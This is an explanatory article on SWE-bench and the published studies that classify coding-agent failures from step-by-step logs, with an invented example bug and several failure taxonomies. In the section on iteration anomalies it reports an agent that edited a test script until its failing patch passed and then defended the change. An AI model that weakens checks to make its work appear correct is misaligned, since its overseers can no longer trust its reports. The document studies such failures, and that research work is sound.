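# How coding agents fail on SWE-bench, according to studies of their step-by-step logs

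## What a SWE-bench run records and how a failure can be read from it

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search a codebase, open and change files, and run commands, one step at a time. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, has become a standard test of such agents. Its score is the percentage of tasks solved, which doesn't show why the agent failed the others. To find out why, researchers read the logs of failed runs and sort them into categories. In any given failure, the agent may have lost track of the state of the repository, started pursuing a different objective, or simply written the wrong fix. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what a task contains, what the log holds and how agents edit files.

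### The task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in *issues*, and developers may respond with a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that the maintainers can merge into the project. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

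In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository at the commit (saved version) just before the fix. It does not see the developers' pull request, which the benchmark splits into the *reference patch* (the code change that resolved the issue) and the new or altered tests.

After the agent submits its patch, a program resets the repository to the old commit, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent's patch doesn't have to resemble the developers' fix, but a single failure in either group leaves the task unresolved. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and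 the developers' fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines.

The studies of failed runs use the original set or one of these variants:

- Lite has 300 of the original tasks, which Jimenez and colleagues picked for being more self-contained, with a focus on bug fixes.
- Verified has 500 of the original tasks, the result of the screening by professional developers in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), though some flawed tests survived it and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the set "Flawed".
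- Pro is harder: Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public, with reference patches that average 107 lines across four files.
- Live is newer: Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all from issues opened since January 2024, and planned monthly additions.

### The log

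The first SWE-bench experiments used no agents. A retrieval program picked some files, and the model read them and wrote a patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Such a run leaves little to study besides the patch. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model work step by step inside a *scaffold*, the program that gives a language model tools, runs its commands and manages its context (the text it receives at each step). With GPT-4 Turbo, this scaffold solved 12.47% of the full set.

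Each such run produces a *trajectory*, a complete log of what happened. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines it as a sequence of triples, each with a thought, an action and the action's result. Newer formats keep the same parts. For example, a step in Harbor's *trajectory format* has fields for the agent's message, its reasoning, the tool call with its arguments, and the observation the environment returned.

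In an invented example, a small Python library reads tables from text files and has an option, `skip_blank`, that leaves out blank rows. A user opens an issue reporting that the option also drops rows in which every value is 0. The cause is the line `return not any(row)` in the function `is_blank`. Python's `any` treats both the number 0 and the empty value `None` as false, so `is_blank` counts a row of zeros as blank. A second file, `cells.py`, converts each empty cell to `None` and the text "0" to the number 0. A successful run, with commands in the style of SWE-agent, could go like this.

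| Step | Thought in the log | Action in the log | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | The issue names `skip_blank`; find where the code uses it | `search_dir skip_blank` | Two matches, both in `reader.py` |
| 2. Open | Look at how the reader decides that a row is blank | `open reader.py 42` | Numbered lines, with `return not any(row)` on line 42 |
| 3. Open | Check what an empty cell looks like at this point | `open cells.py` | The conversion code: empty becomes `None`, "0" becomes 0 |
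| 4. Reproduce | Confirm the bug before changing anything | Create and run `repro.py`, which reads one row of zeros | An empty table |
| 5. Edit | Only rows made up entirely of `None` are blank | Replace line 42 with `return all(cell is None for cell in row)` | The file around line 42, with the new text |
| 6. Test | Run the script again, then the reader's existing tests | `python repro.py`, then `pytest tests/test_reader.py` | The row of zeros appears; 14 tests pass |
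| 7. Submit | The bug is gone and the tests pass | `submit` | The patch: one line removed, one added |

This log does not show the hidden tests. The 14 tests at step 6 were already in the repository, and an agent can pass all of them and still fail the task. A patch at the end of a log is also weak evidence that the agent considered the task finished. Yang and colleagues gave each run a budget of $4, and when a run exceeded it, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed.

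The log can also contain text that the model could no longer see. SWE-agent keeps the last five results in full and shortens each older one to a single line. In a longer version of the invented run, the listing of `cells.py` from step 3 would have dropped out of the model's context by step 9, though it would remain in the log. Yang and colleagues designed this partly to keep outdated file contents away from the model. On Lite, the agent solved 18.0% of tasks this way and 15.0% with the full history in view, a difference of only nine tasks. So when an agent acts on an old version of a file, the model may have overlooked the newer one or the scaffold may have removed it. The log shows the newer version in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the scaffold trims its history.

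### Two ways of editing a file

In SWE-agent's original editor, the agent specifies a range of lines by number and the text to replace them with. This can cause errors because line numbers go out of date when an edit adds or removes lines. Yang and colleagues print an example from a file of 1,891 lines in which the agent tries to delete line 70, one parameter of a function. Deleting it would move every later line up by one, so the parameter `transposition_model` would move from line 71 to line 70, and `solar_position_method` would move to line 71. An agent that then replaced line 71 based on the old listing would overwrite the wrong parameter.

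SWE-agent has two safeguards against this. It displays the surrounding lines after every edit, and it rejects edits that introduce certain errors, such as bad indentation or an undefined name. It rejected the deletion in the example because the rest of the function still used the parameter. But it accepts a misplaced replacement that causes none of these errors. To find such a mistake in a log, a researcher has to work out what the file contained at that moment and compare it with the last listing the agent received. When Yang and colleagues left the original code out of the error message for a rejected edit, agents sometimes based their next edit on the wrong file contents, because those came from a more recent turn.

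The other common interface replaces exact text. In Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the agent quotes the passage to change and supplies the new version. The quoted text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and appear there only once. If the tool finds no match, it changes nothing and returns an error. This "old text not found" error recurs in trajectories under various wordings.

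This error is unusually good evidence because the tool checks the agent's quotation against the file at the moment of the edit. If nothing matches, the agent was wrong about what the file contains, and nobody has to interpret its thoughts to establish that. The earlier log may show why. If the quoted passage appears word for word in an earlier listing and the agent has since changed that part of the file, the agent was working from an outdated version. If the passage appears in no listing, the agent made it up or guessed. If it differs from a recent listing by one space, the agent miscopied it, which is a very minor error. Tools also differ in strictness. CommonsWare's *text edit* normalizes line endings before comparing, so a quotation that fails in one scaffold may succeed in another. Counts of these errors from different scaffolds are therefore hard to compare. The related error for several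 matches means only that the quotation was too short to identify one place in the file.

A successful replacement shows much less, only that the quoted passage appeared exactly once in the file at that moment. A shorter quotation confirms less of the file's contents. The agent can quote `return not any(row)` correctly and still be wrong about what `cells.py` does to an empty cell, which other functions call `is_blank`, or what the user asked for.

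### Five kinds of failure

Test results alone do not separate the explanations either. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches by which tests pass, using "Breaking Resolved" for a patch that passes every fail-to-pass test but breaks some existing behavior, and "No-Op" for one that breaks nothing and passes no fail-to-pass test. Runs with quite different histories can end in the same outcome. The five-way working distinction below is this reference's own, and the published studies mostly use other categories. The invented bug can illustrate all five.

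Suppose the agent opens `cells.py` at step 3 and the log shows that empty cells become `None`. At step 12, the agent writes that empty cells are empty strings and changes the line to `return all(cell == "" for cell in row)`. This is *lost state*, in which the agent was shown the correct contents or result earlier but now acts on an outdated or wrong version. The log has to contain both the earlier correct output and a later action that makes sense only if something else were true. The clearest case would be a failed replacement that quotes a passage the agent had already rewritten.

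Another agent could produce the same patch without ever opening `cells.py` or printing a row, because it assumed that empty cells are empty strings. This agent could not have lost the correct information, since it never had it. It made an *unverified assumption*, a false belief about the repository or environment that it never checked. Part of the evidence is that the correct information never appeared, so a researcher has to check everything the environment returned before the edit, including search results and error messages. A reader who looks only at the patch, or only at the last few steps, cannot distinguish this run from the previous one.

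In a *wrong fix*, the agent understands the code and the task but writes an incorrect change. For example, the agent has read `cells.py` and notes just before the edit that empty cells are `None` and that rows of zeros must stay. It then writes `any(cell is None for cell in row)` where it needed `all`, so the code drops every row with at least one empty cell. The log supports this reading if the agent correctly describes the code and the request shortly before the edit, then writes a change that does not do what its description requires.

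All three runs would probably end as Breaking Resolved. Each patch keeps rows of zeros, so the fail-to-pass test passes. But the first two patches, which are identical, now let blank rows through, and the third removes partly filled rows. Existing tests that cover those cases would fail.

Researchers need a different kind of evidence to study an agent's goals, so they compare what the agent said it was doing at different times. For example, an agent's first thought after reading the issue might be that the user finds `skip_blank` confusing and wants the documentation to say that rows of zeros count as blank. The agent then finds the right function, rewrites the description above it and submits. This is a *misread task*, in which the agent misunderstands the request from the start. The log would show a wrong statement of the goal at the beginning and steps consistent with that goal to the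 end. Misreadings should be less likely on Pro, because Deng and colleagues add a list of written requirements to each issue and, where it matters, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect.

With a *changed objective*, the agent starts on the task as given but later works towards something else. For example, the agent correctly says that rows of zeros must stay, and reproduces the bug. It then runs the project's whole test suite, finds an unrelated failure in date formatting, spends the rest of the run on that and submits a patch to `dates.py`. The correct early statement is needed as evidence, because without it the agent could equally have misread the task. The agent must also pursue the new goal for its own sake. If it repairs the date code to get the tests running and then returns to `is_blank`, its objective hasn't changed. The objective also stays the same if the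 agent edits `dates.py` because it wrongly believes the date code causes the missing rows.

Both of these runs end as a No-Op. The date repair doesn't count toward the score because SWE-bench doesn't score tests that fail both with and without the reference patch. Jimenez and colleagues found that most of the unresolved patches from their 2023 models passed no fail-to-pass tests, and most of those were No-Ops, so a large share of failures would look like these two if judged only by their outcomes.

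Real logs are often less detailed than these invented ones. Some agents write only a one-line thought before an edit, or none, so the log does not record what the agent believed about empty cells or how it interpreted the task. Such a log shows only that the patch was wrong. Calling every such run a wrong fix would inflate that category, which also requires evidence that the agent had understood the code and the request.

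## The SWE-agent categories of 2024 and the studies that reused them

When Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent in 2024, they also sorted its failed runs by cause. Those runs used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the percentages for each cause are mainly of historical interest. But later researchers kept the method of giving each failed run one label from a fixed list, and some of their labels closely resemble the originals.

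### Nine categories and a model judge

Yang and colleagues studied 248 unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite and defined nine failure categories based on behavior they had seen in the logs. They labelled 15 of the runs by hand. To label all 248, they used a *model judge*, a language model that assigns failure categories to trajectories. The judge, GPT-4o, received each run's trajectory, the agent's patch and the reference patch, and chose one category.

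| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Failed to reproduce | The agent tried to trigger the reported problem and could not |
| Failed to find relevant file | At no point did the agent see the file that needed the fix |
| Failed to find edit location | The agent looked at the right file but missed the part that needed changing |
| Overly specific implementation | The agent made a relevant change that is too narrow: it may fix the case in the issue but change the behavior in more general cases |
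| Incorrect implementation | The agent changed a sensible part of the code, but the change does not solve the problem |
| Ran out of budget | The agent appeared to be heading for a solution when the run ended |
| Failed edit recovery | The agent entered an edit loop, making failing edits again and again without recovering |
| Gave up prematurely | The agent stopped after meeting a difficulty |
| Other | Some other problem prevented a solution |

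Incorrect or overly specific implementation accounted for 129 runs (52.0%), and failed edit recovery accounted for 58 (23.4%). The other six categories accounted for the remaining 61 runs.

The judge's labels matched the researchers' on 13 of the 15 hand-labelled runs (87%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 98%. If the 15 runs resembled the rest, about eight were implementation failures and three or four were edit loops, so only three or four tested the judge on all the rarer categories combined. Access to the reference patch would have helped the judge identify changes that were wrong or in the wrong place, but it would have been less useful for working out why the agent made them.

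The labels also differ from a plain record of how each run ended. In the main Lite results, 93 of the 246 unresolved runs hit the $4 cost limit, or 38%. Yet all six of the smaller categories together, including "ran out of budget", cover less than 25% of failures. Many runs that ended for lack of money must therefore carry another label, such as incorrect implementation or failed edit recovery. (The failure analysis has 248 unresolved runs rather than 246, possibly because it used one of the repeat runs, two of which solved 52 tasks instead of 54.)

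Yang and colleagues ran the same setup six times on Lite. It solved about 54 of the 300 tasks in each run, but 98 tasks at least once. Because the agent could fail a task in one run and solve it in another, labeling a failed attempt "incorrect implementation" does not mean that the task was beyond the model.

### What counts as a failed edit

In the category "failed edit recovery", a failed edit is one rejected by SWE-agent's *linter*, a program that examines code without executing it and checks for bad indentation, undefined names and similar errors. An agent can know exactly what a file contains and still fail this check because it put too few spaces at the start of a line. Repeated failed edits are therefore not necessarily evidence of lost state, where the agent no longer knows what the file contains.

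On the full benchmark, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one failed edit. Among those runs, the median was three and the maximum was 33. Solved runs had fewer failed edits, but 113 of the 286 (39.5%) still had at least one.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how often agents recover from these errors. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one failure. If both figures describe the same attempts, the linter rejected about 22% of first tries. Success here means that the linter accepted an edit, not that the agent solved the task. Difficult edits are more likely to fail on the first try and remain difficult on the second, so the drop doesn't prove that an error makes the agent worse at editing.

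The researchers counted a recovery when a successful edit immediately followed a streak of failed ones. They found 810 recoveries, after an average of 2.2 failed edits, and 555 streaks that ended in some other action, after an average of 5.59. This definition of recovery is a bit harsh, because an agent that stops to reread the file counts as not having recovered, even though rereading is arguably the sensible thing to do.

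SWE-agent's error messages give another reason to doubt that these loops come from outdated beliefs about the file. When SWE-agent rejects an edit, it shows the agent the error, the file as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code, so the correct contents are in the most recent message. An agent that then makes the same indentation mistake again probably has trouble writing well-formed code. It could still be confused about the file, for example if it copied from the rejected version, but the loop alone does not establish that.

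The linter may cause some loops. In the earlier example of the deleted function parameter, the agent would have to remove every use of the parameter first, or make all the changes in a single edit. The function was too long to fit in SWE-agent's file viewer, which shows at most 100 lines at a time. An agent with a correct plan could therefore have several edits rejected before it found an order that the linter accepted. The linter still helped overall, as the agent solved 18.0% of Lite with it and 15.0% without it. Without the special edit command, the agent solved 10.3%.

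Some of the 58 edit loops may still be cases of lost state, such as an agent using line numbers that an earlier edit had made obsolete. A loop caused by a missing indent would not be lost state, but the published category does not separate the two.

### Fixed rules in SWE-smith

Some of the same researchers later tried sorting failures without a judge. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, created about 50,000 training tasks by inserting bugs into working code. They then trained an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 successful agent runs, most of them by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same scaffold. To sort the failures, they wrote a decision tree that a program can follow:

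1. Did the run end because of an error, such as a broken environment or badly formatted replies? If so, the label is "error". If the run exceeded the model's context window, the label is "context".
2. Did the run hit the limit of 75 steps or $2 before the agent changed any source file other than tests? If so, the agent was stuck. The label is "stuck at localization" if it had not run any test commands, and "stuck at reproduction" if it had.
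3. Did the run hit a limit after the agent had changed source files? The program then compares those files with the reference patch. If the agent missed at least one file that the reference patch modifies, the label is "incorrect localization (stuck)". Otherwise it is "incorrect edit (stuck)".
4. Did the agent submit on its own? The program makes the same comparison, and the label is "incorrect localization" or "incorrect edit".

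These rules always give the same log the same label, so the labels don't depend on a judge's reading. The labels show that SWE-agent-LM-32B hit a limit in 53% of its failures, often before it had changed any source code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely hit the limits. In the SWE-smith study, Yang and colleagues call localization the dominant failure mode, but "stuck at localization" means only that the agent had neither changed source code nor run a test. The agent could have found the right function early and then kept reading.

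The larger problem is that the rules compare only files. In the invented `skip_blank` example, the agents with lost state, an unverified assumption, a wrong fix and a misread task all changed `reader.py`, the file that needed the fix, so the rules would label all four failures "incorrect edit". The fifth agent, whose objective changed, submitted a patch to `dates.py`. The rules would label its failure "incorrect localization", the same label they would give an agent that looked for the bug in the wrong place.

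The SWE-smith study also measured repetition. More than 25% of SWE-agent-LM-32B's runs contained the same command at least ten times in a row, compared with less than 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Runs with such a streak failed 89% of the time. Commands for viewing a file, rather than editing one, made up 73% of the longest streaks. The count ignores which file the agent viewed, so an agent that read ten different files in a row would count as repetitive.

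As in the original SWE-agent, the trained model could see only the five most recent tool outputs. Some of this reading may therefore have been a return to earlier parts of long files to recover what the scaffold had removed, which would be reasonable even if it used up steps. The count leaves out the commands' arguments, so it can't separate this from aimless reading.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether stopping the repetition would help. The scaffold warned the agent after four views in a row, or after six repetitions of any other command. If the streak continued, the scaffold had the model regenerate its next action, up to ten times, until it produced a different command. Repetition fell sharply, but the number of solved tasks dropped slightly, to 192 out of 500. The researchers suggest that repetition is a symptom of a task being too hard for the model. Preventing a behavior that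 strongly predicts failure may therefore not raise the score, although preventing malformed edits did raise it in the SWE-agent study's linter comparison.

### SWE-bench Pro and the last 20 turns

For SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues returned to a model judge, this time GPT-5. They drew up categories from heuristics and a random sample of runs, then gave the judge the last 20 turns of each failed run. The judge wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one category. They report that the judge's labels matched human labels better with 20 turns than with 10 or 40. They don't give their own agreement rate and instead cite the 87% from SWE-agent, but that figure came from a different judge that used different categories and also had the reference patch.

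The main definitions are as follows:

- Wrong solution: the patch is valid code but is incorrect, incomplete or misses the core problem.
- Syntax error: the agent changed the target files but left code that does not compile or run.
- Incorrect file: the agent understood the general goal but did not find the right file or function.
- Tool use: the agent used its tools incorrectly, and this kept it from gathering information or applying changes.
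- Endless file reading: the agent kept reading and searching without ever starting on a change.
- Misunderstood problem statement: the agent misinterpreted the task and worked consistently towards the wrong goal.
- Other: everything else, including runs that exceeded a cost or time limit through inefficient work.

The published counts add categories for instruction following, edge cases, long context and loops, and leave out endless file reading and misunderstood problem statement. Deng and colleagues give separate percentages for runs that submitted a patch and runs that did not. The table below shows these percentages recalculated as shares of all labelled failures for each model, with edge cases counted under "other".

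| Model | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Incorrect file | Instruction following | Tool use | Long context | Stuck in loop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 23% | 4% | 2% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 11% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 70% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 19% | 30% | 2% | 1% | 39% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
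| GPT-4o | 33% | 26% | 8% | 4% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 23% | 9% | 1% | 42% | 1% | 10% | 2% |

The six models differ widely in how they fail. Wrong solutions are the largest group for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 solved the most tasks, but 70% of its failures are labeled as tool-use failures. Sonnet 4 more often filled its context window or got stuck in a loop. In their discussion, Deng and colleagues also attribute 17.0% of Sonnet 4's failures to endless file reading. Their table has no such category, so these may be mostly the same runs it lists as loops. They also define misunderstood problem statements as a type of failure but don't report what share of failures it accounts for.

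The counts include 789 failed runs for GPT-4o, although the public set has only 731 tasks. They include 689 for Opus 4.1, but a solve rate of 22.7% would leave about 565 failures. The researchers may have counted some runs twice or combined several batches. Some of the tasks are also faulty, so a failure labeled as the agent's mistake can be caused by the benchmark. The percentages are good enough to show that the models fail in different ways, but they aren't reliable enough for small differences to be meaningful.

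Cost limits probably explain part of the pattern too. In the analyzed runs, which were limited to 50 turns and $2, Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solved 25.9%. In the main results, Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and GPT-5 solved 41.8%. Deng and colleagues mention the turn limit for those results but no cost limit. If the cost limit is the main difference, many of the failures in the table would have been successes with more money. A label such as "tool use" may then describe what the agent was doing when its budget ran out, rather than a problem that would have kept it from solving the task.

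SWE-EVO, another coding benchmark with a model judge, also has categories for instruction following and for giving up. Its researchers did not validate the judge against human labels, so its percentages have even less support than those from SWE-agent, which had at least 15 hand-labelled runs.

### Edit loops after 2024

Edit loops seem to have become much rarer. The 2026 RepoLaunch paper analyzed failures on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang and Windows, which extend the Live benchmark to more programming languages and another operating system. It found edit loops in less than 4% of failures, compared with 23.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's failures in 2024.

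The studies used different models and tasks, so the difference of almost 20 percentage points doesn't show that edit loops became less common. Both figures are also shares of failures. If an agent gets worse at something else, or takes on tasks with more difficult fixes, edit loops will make up a smaller share even if they happen just as often.

The meaning of an edit loop also depends on the editing tool. In SWE-agent, an edit failed when the linter rejected it, and the linter checked only Python files. It would have accepted a broken edit to a Java file, and the error would have appeared only when the agent tried to compile the code. With a tool that replaces exact text, an edit fails when the text the agent quotes doesn't match the file. Agents having much the same difficulty could therefore produce very different numbers of failed edits, depending on the tool and the programming language.

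Judges can also put similar behavior under different labels. In the SWE-bench Pro analysis, the judge labeled none of GPT-4o's 789 failures as loops, and it put all 220 of the runs without a submission under "tool use". Edit loops made up nearly a quarter of failures on easier tasks for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the same period. It seems more likely that the judge put some of GPT-4o's loops under "tool use" or "syntax error" than that GPT-4o never got into one.

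Still, the decline is probably real. Newer models are better at writing well-formed code, and malformed code usually caused the loops in the SWE-agent study. Measuring the decline would require running old and new models on the same tasks, with the same editor and the same definition of a failed edit.

### Sorting the categories by cause

None of these lists has a category for lost state or changed objective, but such failures may still have occurred. A judge that has to choose one label from a list will put them under another label, and most of the categories are broad enough to contain several of the five kinds of failure.

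The categories "incorrect implementation", "wrong solution" and "incorrect edit" are closest to a wrong fix, but their definitions require only that the change was wrong, while a wrong fix also requires that the agent understood the code and the task. In the `skip_blank` example, the agent that forgot what `cells.py` does to empty cells and the agent that never looked submitted the same patch, and a judge could reasonably call both an incorrect implementation. The 52.0% from SWE-agent is therefore closer to an upper limit on wrong fixes than to an estimate of them.

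"Overly specific implementation" is also ambiguous because it can describe either a wrong fix or a misread task. Suppose the issue shows a table with three columns, and the agent adds a special case that keeps rows of exactly three zeros. This is a wrong fix if the agent had written that all rows of zeros must stay, but a misread task if it believed that the user only cared about three-column tables. The patch is the same in both cases, so a reader could only tell them apart from the agent's earlier thoughts.

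The location categories are better evidence of whether an agent lost state. An agent that "never opened or saw the correct file" can't have forgotten that file's contents, unless a search result had shown them. It more likely acted on an unverified assumption about where the cause was, or ran out of time before finding it. "Failed to find edit location" is less clear because the agent did view the correct file. It may have overlooked the relevant function, misunderstood it, or read it and later remembered it wrongly. SWE-smith's "incorrect localization" is broader, since it also covers an agent that fixed one of two necessary files and forgot the other.

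Edit loops, syntax errors, tool errors and endless reading describe what the agent did, and each could result from several of the five kinds. An agent might get a tool error because it quoted text it had already replaced, which points to lost state, or because it misspelled a command. Long context is especially easy to misread, since a run that fills the context window may stop without the agent having acted on outdated information. "Ran out of budget" and "failed to reproduce" fit none of the five kinds, because an agent can run out of money or fail to trigger a bug without any mistaken belief.

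"Misunderstood problem statement" is by definition a misread task, and it is the only category here that matches one of the five kinds directly. But in Deng and colleagues' example, an agent builds a complex environment for reproducing a problem when the task is a simple refactoring (a reorganization of code that keeps its behavior). The agent may have misunderstood the task from the start, or it may have understood it, begun with a small test, and gradually turned the test environment into its main project, which would be a changed objective. A judge would need to read what the agent wrote at the beginning to distinguish the two, and a judge that receives only the last 20 turns of a 50-turn run would lack that text.

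The same gap can hide lost state. If the agent read `cells.py` at turn 10 and made its mistaken edit at turn 45, the last 20 turns would include the edit but not the evidence that the agent had already seen the correct information. The mistake would look like an unverified assumption, and the run would probably be labeled a wrong solution under the available categories.

"Instruction following" could cover a requirement that the agent misread, forgot, or decided to ignore. "Gave up prematurely" seems closer to a changed objective, since the agent stops trying to solve the task, though it may not have a new goal to work towards. It may believe that the task is impossible in its environment, which would be an unverified assumption if it never checked. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to read what the agent wrote just before it stopped.

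## 150 failed issues classified by hand

The categories in the previous section came mostly from model judges and fixed rules. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people read the logs. They also compared agents with a *pipeline*, a program that runs a language model through a fixed series of stages. An agent can try something, look at the result and try again, so the comparison helps show which failures depend on being able to do this.

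### How the researchers chose and read the cases

OpenHands is an agent, and so is Tools + Claude, a simpler scaffold from Anthropic. Agentless is a pipeline that always locates the relevant code, then writes a patch, then validates it. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the differences between them should come mainly from the scaffolds. OpenHands solved 53.0% of SWE-bench Verified, Agentless 50.8% and Tools + Claude 49.0%.

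Liu and colleagues took the logs from the benchmark's public repository. At least one tool had failed on 329 of the 500 issues, and the researchers picked 150 of these at random. Of the 150, 38 were easy (under 15 minutes), 92 were medium (up to an hour) and 20 were hard, based on the benchmark's estimates of how long a human would need. The researchers report a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but it is about 6 for a sample of 150 from 329.

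Two annotators first read 50 OpenHands runs, proposed categories independently and merged them into a list of nine. Four annotators then worked through the sample, with two reading each case. They could give a case several labels, and noted the step where the decisive failure appeared, its cause and its effects. This took about 620 hours, or roughly four per issue.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The values ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 for the labels and the decisive step, which is substantial agreement by the usual standards. Fewer than 8% of cases needed a group discussion. This is much better support than the 15 hand-labelled runs behind the SWE-agent percentages. But it shows only that the annotators applied the categories in similar ways, and a category could still mix two causes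 even if they agreed perfectly.

### Nine categories and 25 subcategories

The scheme has three phases: localization, repair, and iteration and validation. The table shows how often each tool received each label.

| Phase and category | Subcategories | Agentless | OpenHands | Tools + Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization: issue misleading | No further division | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Localization: superficial information matching | Keywords, code cited in the issue, error trace | 51 | 24 | 31 |
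| Repair: fix strategy defects | Overfitting to one case, evasive repair, redundant reimplementation | 21 | 37 | 37 |
| Repair: implementation defects | Algorithm, control flow, boundary cases, data processing, domain knowledge | 44 | 51 | 54 |
| Repair: incomplete repair | Inheritance, interface contracts, coordinated logic, recurring patterns | 21 | 24 | 33 |
| Repair: issue interference | No further division | 5 | 7 | 4 |
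| Iteration: reproduction or verification failure | Failed reproduction, inadequate checks, misread output | 0 | 41 | 42 |
| Iteration: iteration anomalies | Unproductive cycling, blind switching, abandoned checks, weakened checks | 0 | 20 | 22 |
| Iteration: context amnesia | No further division | 0 | 5 | 6 |

These counts add up to 595, but Liu and colleagues report 342 "failure instances". The 342 may be the number of failed runs. The three tools failed 736 times on the 329 issues, so a random 150 issues would contain about 336 failed runs. Liu and colleagues don't publish counts for the 25 subcategories, which limits what readers can conclude about the narrower ones.

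In *superficial information matching*, the tool chooses where to make a change based on a surface clue. A failed attempt at a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library (task sympy-12420), went like this:

1. The tool saw a crash whose error trace ended in `radsimp.py`, at the line `g = a[0]`. The message said that the index was out of range.
2. It edited `radsimp.py` to handle the error there.
3. The cause was in another file, `sqrtdenest.py`, which passed an empty tuple (a list with no items) to a function in `radsimp.py`. The fix needed a check in `sqrtdenest.py`, before that call.

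*Issue misleading* means the tool follows a wrong suggestion in the issue about where to make the change. In one scikit-learn issue, the reporter proposed adding an argument to a function that packages the output. The tool worked on the output code, although the problem arose earlier, when the library converted its inputs. *Issue interference* happens in the repair phase, when the tool adopts a misleading suggestion about the fix itself.

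The *iteration anomalies* include three behaviors. In unproductive cycling, the agent keeps rewriting the same code with trivial differences, such as new variable names. In blind switching, it abandons a failed approach and tries an unrelated one, sometimes leaving incompatible pieces of both in the code. It can also retreat from validation, for example by weakening a test until its patch passes. In task django-16454, the agent's patch failed its tests, so it changed the test script and argued that this would "better match real Django usage".

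The category *context amnesia* covers agents that lose their original objective or no longer understand the current state of the code. An agent lost its objective in django-17084, where it identified the reported error, ran into an unrelated setup error and then shifted its focus away from the issue. Liu and colleagues write that agents more often lose track of their own edits. For instance, an agent may try to replace text from the original version of a file it has since edited.

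### What an agent's freedom to iterate changes

The table shows zeros for Agentless in the third phase because its design never has it revise a patch in response to a result. It therefore has no opportunity to misread a result or lose track of an earlier edit.

Agentless did worse than OpenHands at localization. It made a localization error in 51.3% of its failed issues and was labeled for superficial matching about twice as often as OpenHands. This makes sense because an agent like OpenHands can run a test after editing the wrong file, see that the bug is still there and keep looking.

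Errors in iteration or validation appeared in 49.1% of the failed issues for OpenHands and 51.7% for Tools + Claude. For OpenHands, the share rose from 27% on easy issues to 54% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones. For Tools + Claude, it was 43% on easy issues, 57% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones, though the hard group is small.

These percentages do not mean that iteration caused half of the agents' failures. Suppose a pipeline and an agent start with the same wrong idea about a bug. The pipeline writes a patch and stops, so its failure gets a repair label. The agent writes the same patch, sees a test fail and tries ten small variations, so its failure gets both the repair label and a label for unproductive cycling. The cycling wasted time, but the agent would have failed even without it. Counting only the decisive step of each run would help, but the published results don't break those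 steps down by category.

### A second agent as reviewer

Liu and colleagues concluded that about 65% of failures came from flawed reasoning, 25% from missing knowledge and 10% from trouble with the environment. They thought an agent stuck on a bad plan might need outside criticism, so they added a second agent, the Expert, to OpenHands. The main agent had to consult the Expert at key points, such as before writing a fix. The Expert also reviewed the run every 25 rounds, but this could happen only once because runs were limited to 40 rounds.

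In task django-11239, the agent had to pass security settings from Django to `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client. It planned to pass them as command-line arguments and showed this plan to the Expert. The Expert replied that `psql` reads these settings from environment variables, and the agent changed its plan before writing the code.

The original failure on this task is labeled "insufficient domain knowledge". But the Expert ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model could produce the right answer when asked to review the plan. The agent's problem was closer to an unverified assumption than to missing knowledge.

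The two-agent version solved 24 of the 108 sampled issues on which OpenHands had failed (22.2%). Seven of the 24 were easy, 16 were medium and one was hard. The Expert corrected a misread test result in six of the 24. Two of OpenHands' five context amnesia labels were on issues that the two-agent version solved, but two cases are too few to show that review prevents this problem.

Because results vary from run to run, some of the 24 successes may have come from having a second attempt. The researchers did not report a second attempt by the original agent with the same model. They did run OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved only seven of the 108, so retrying alone may not explain the whole improvement. The Expert's instructions also listed failure modes derived partly from these same issues, so a fairer test would use issues the researchers had not already studied.

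### Right files and longer runs

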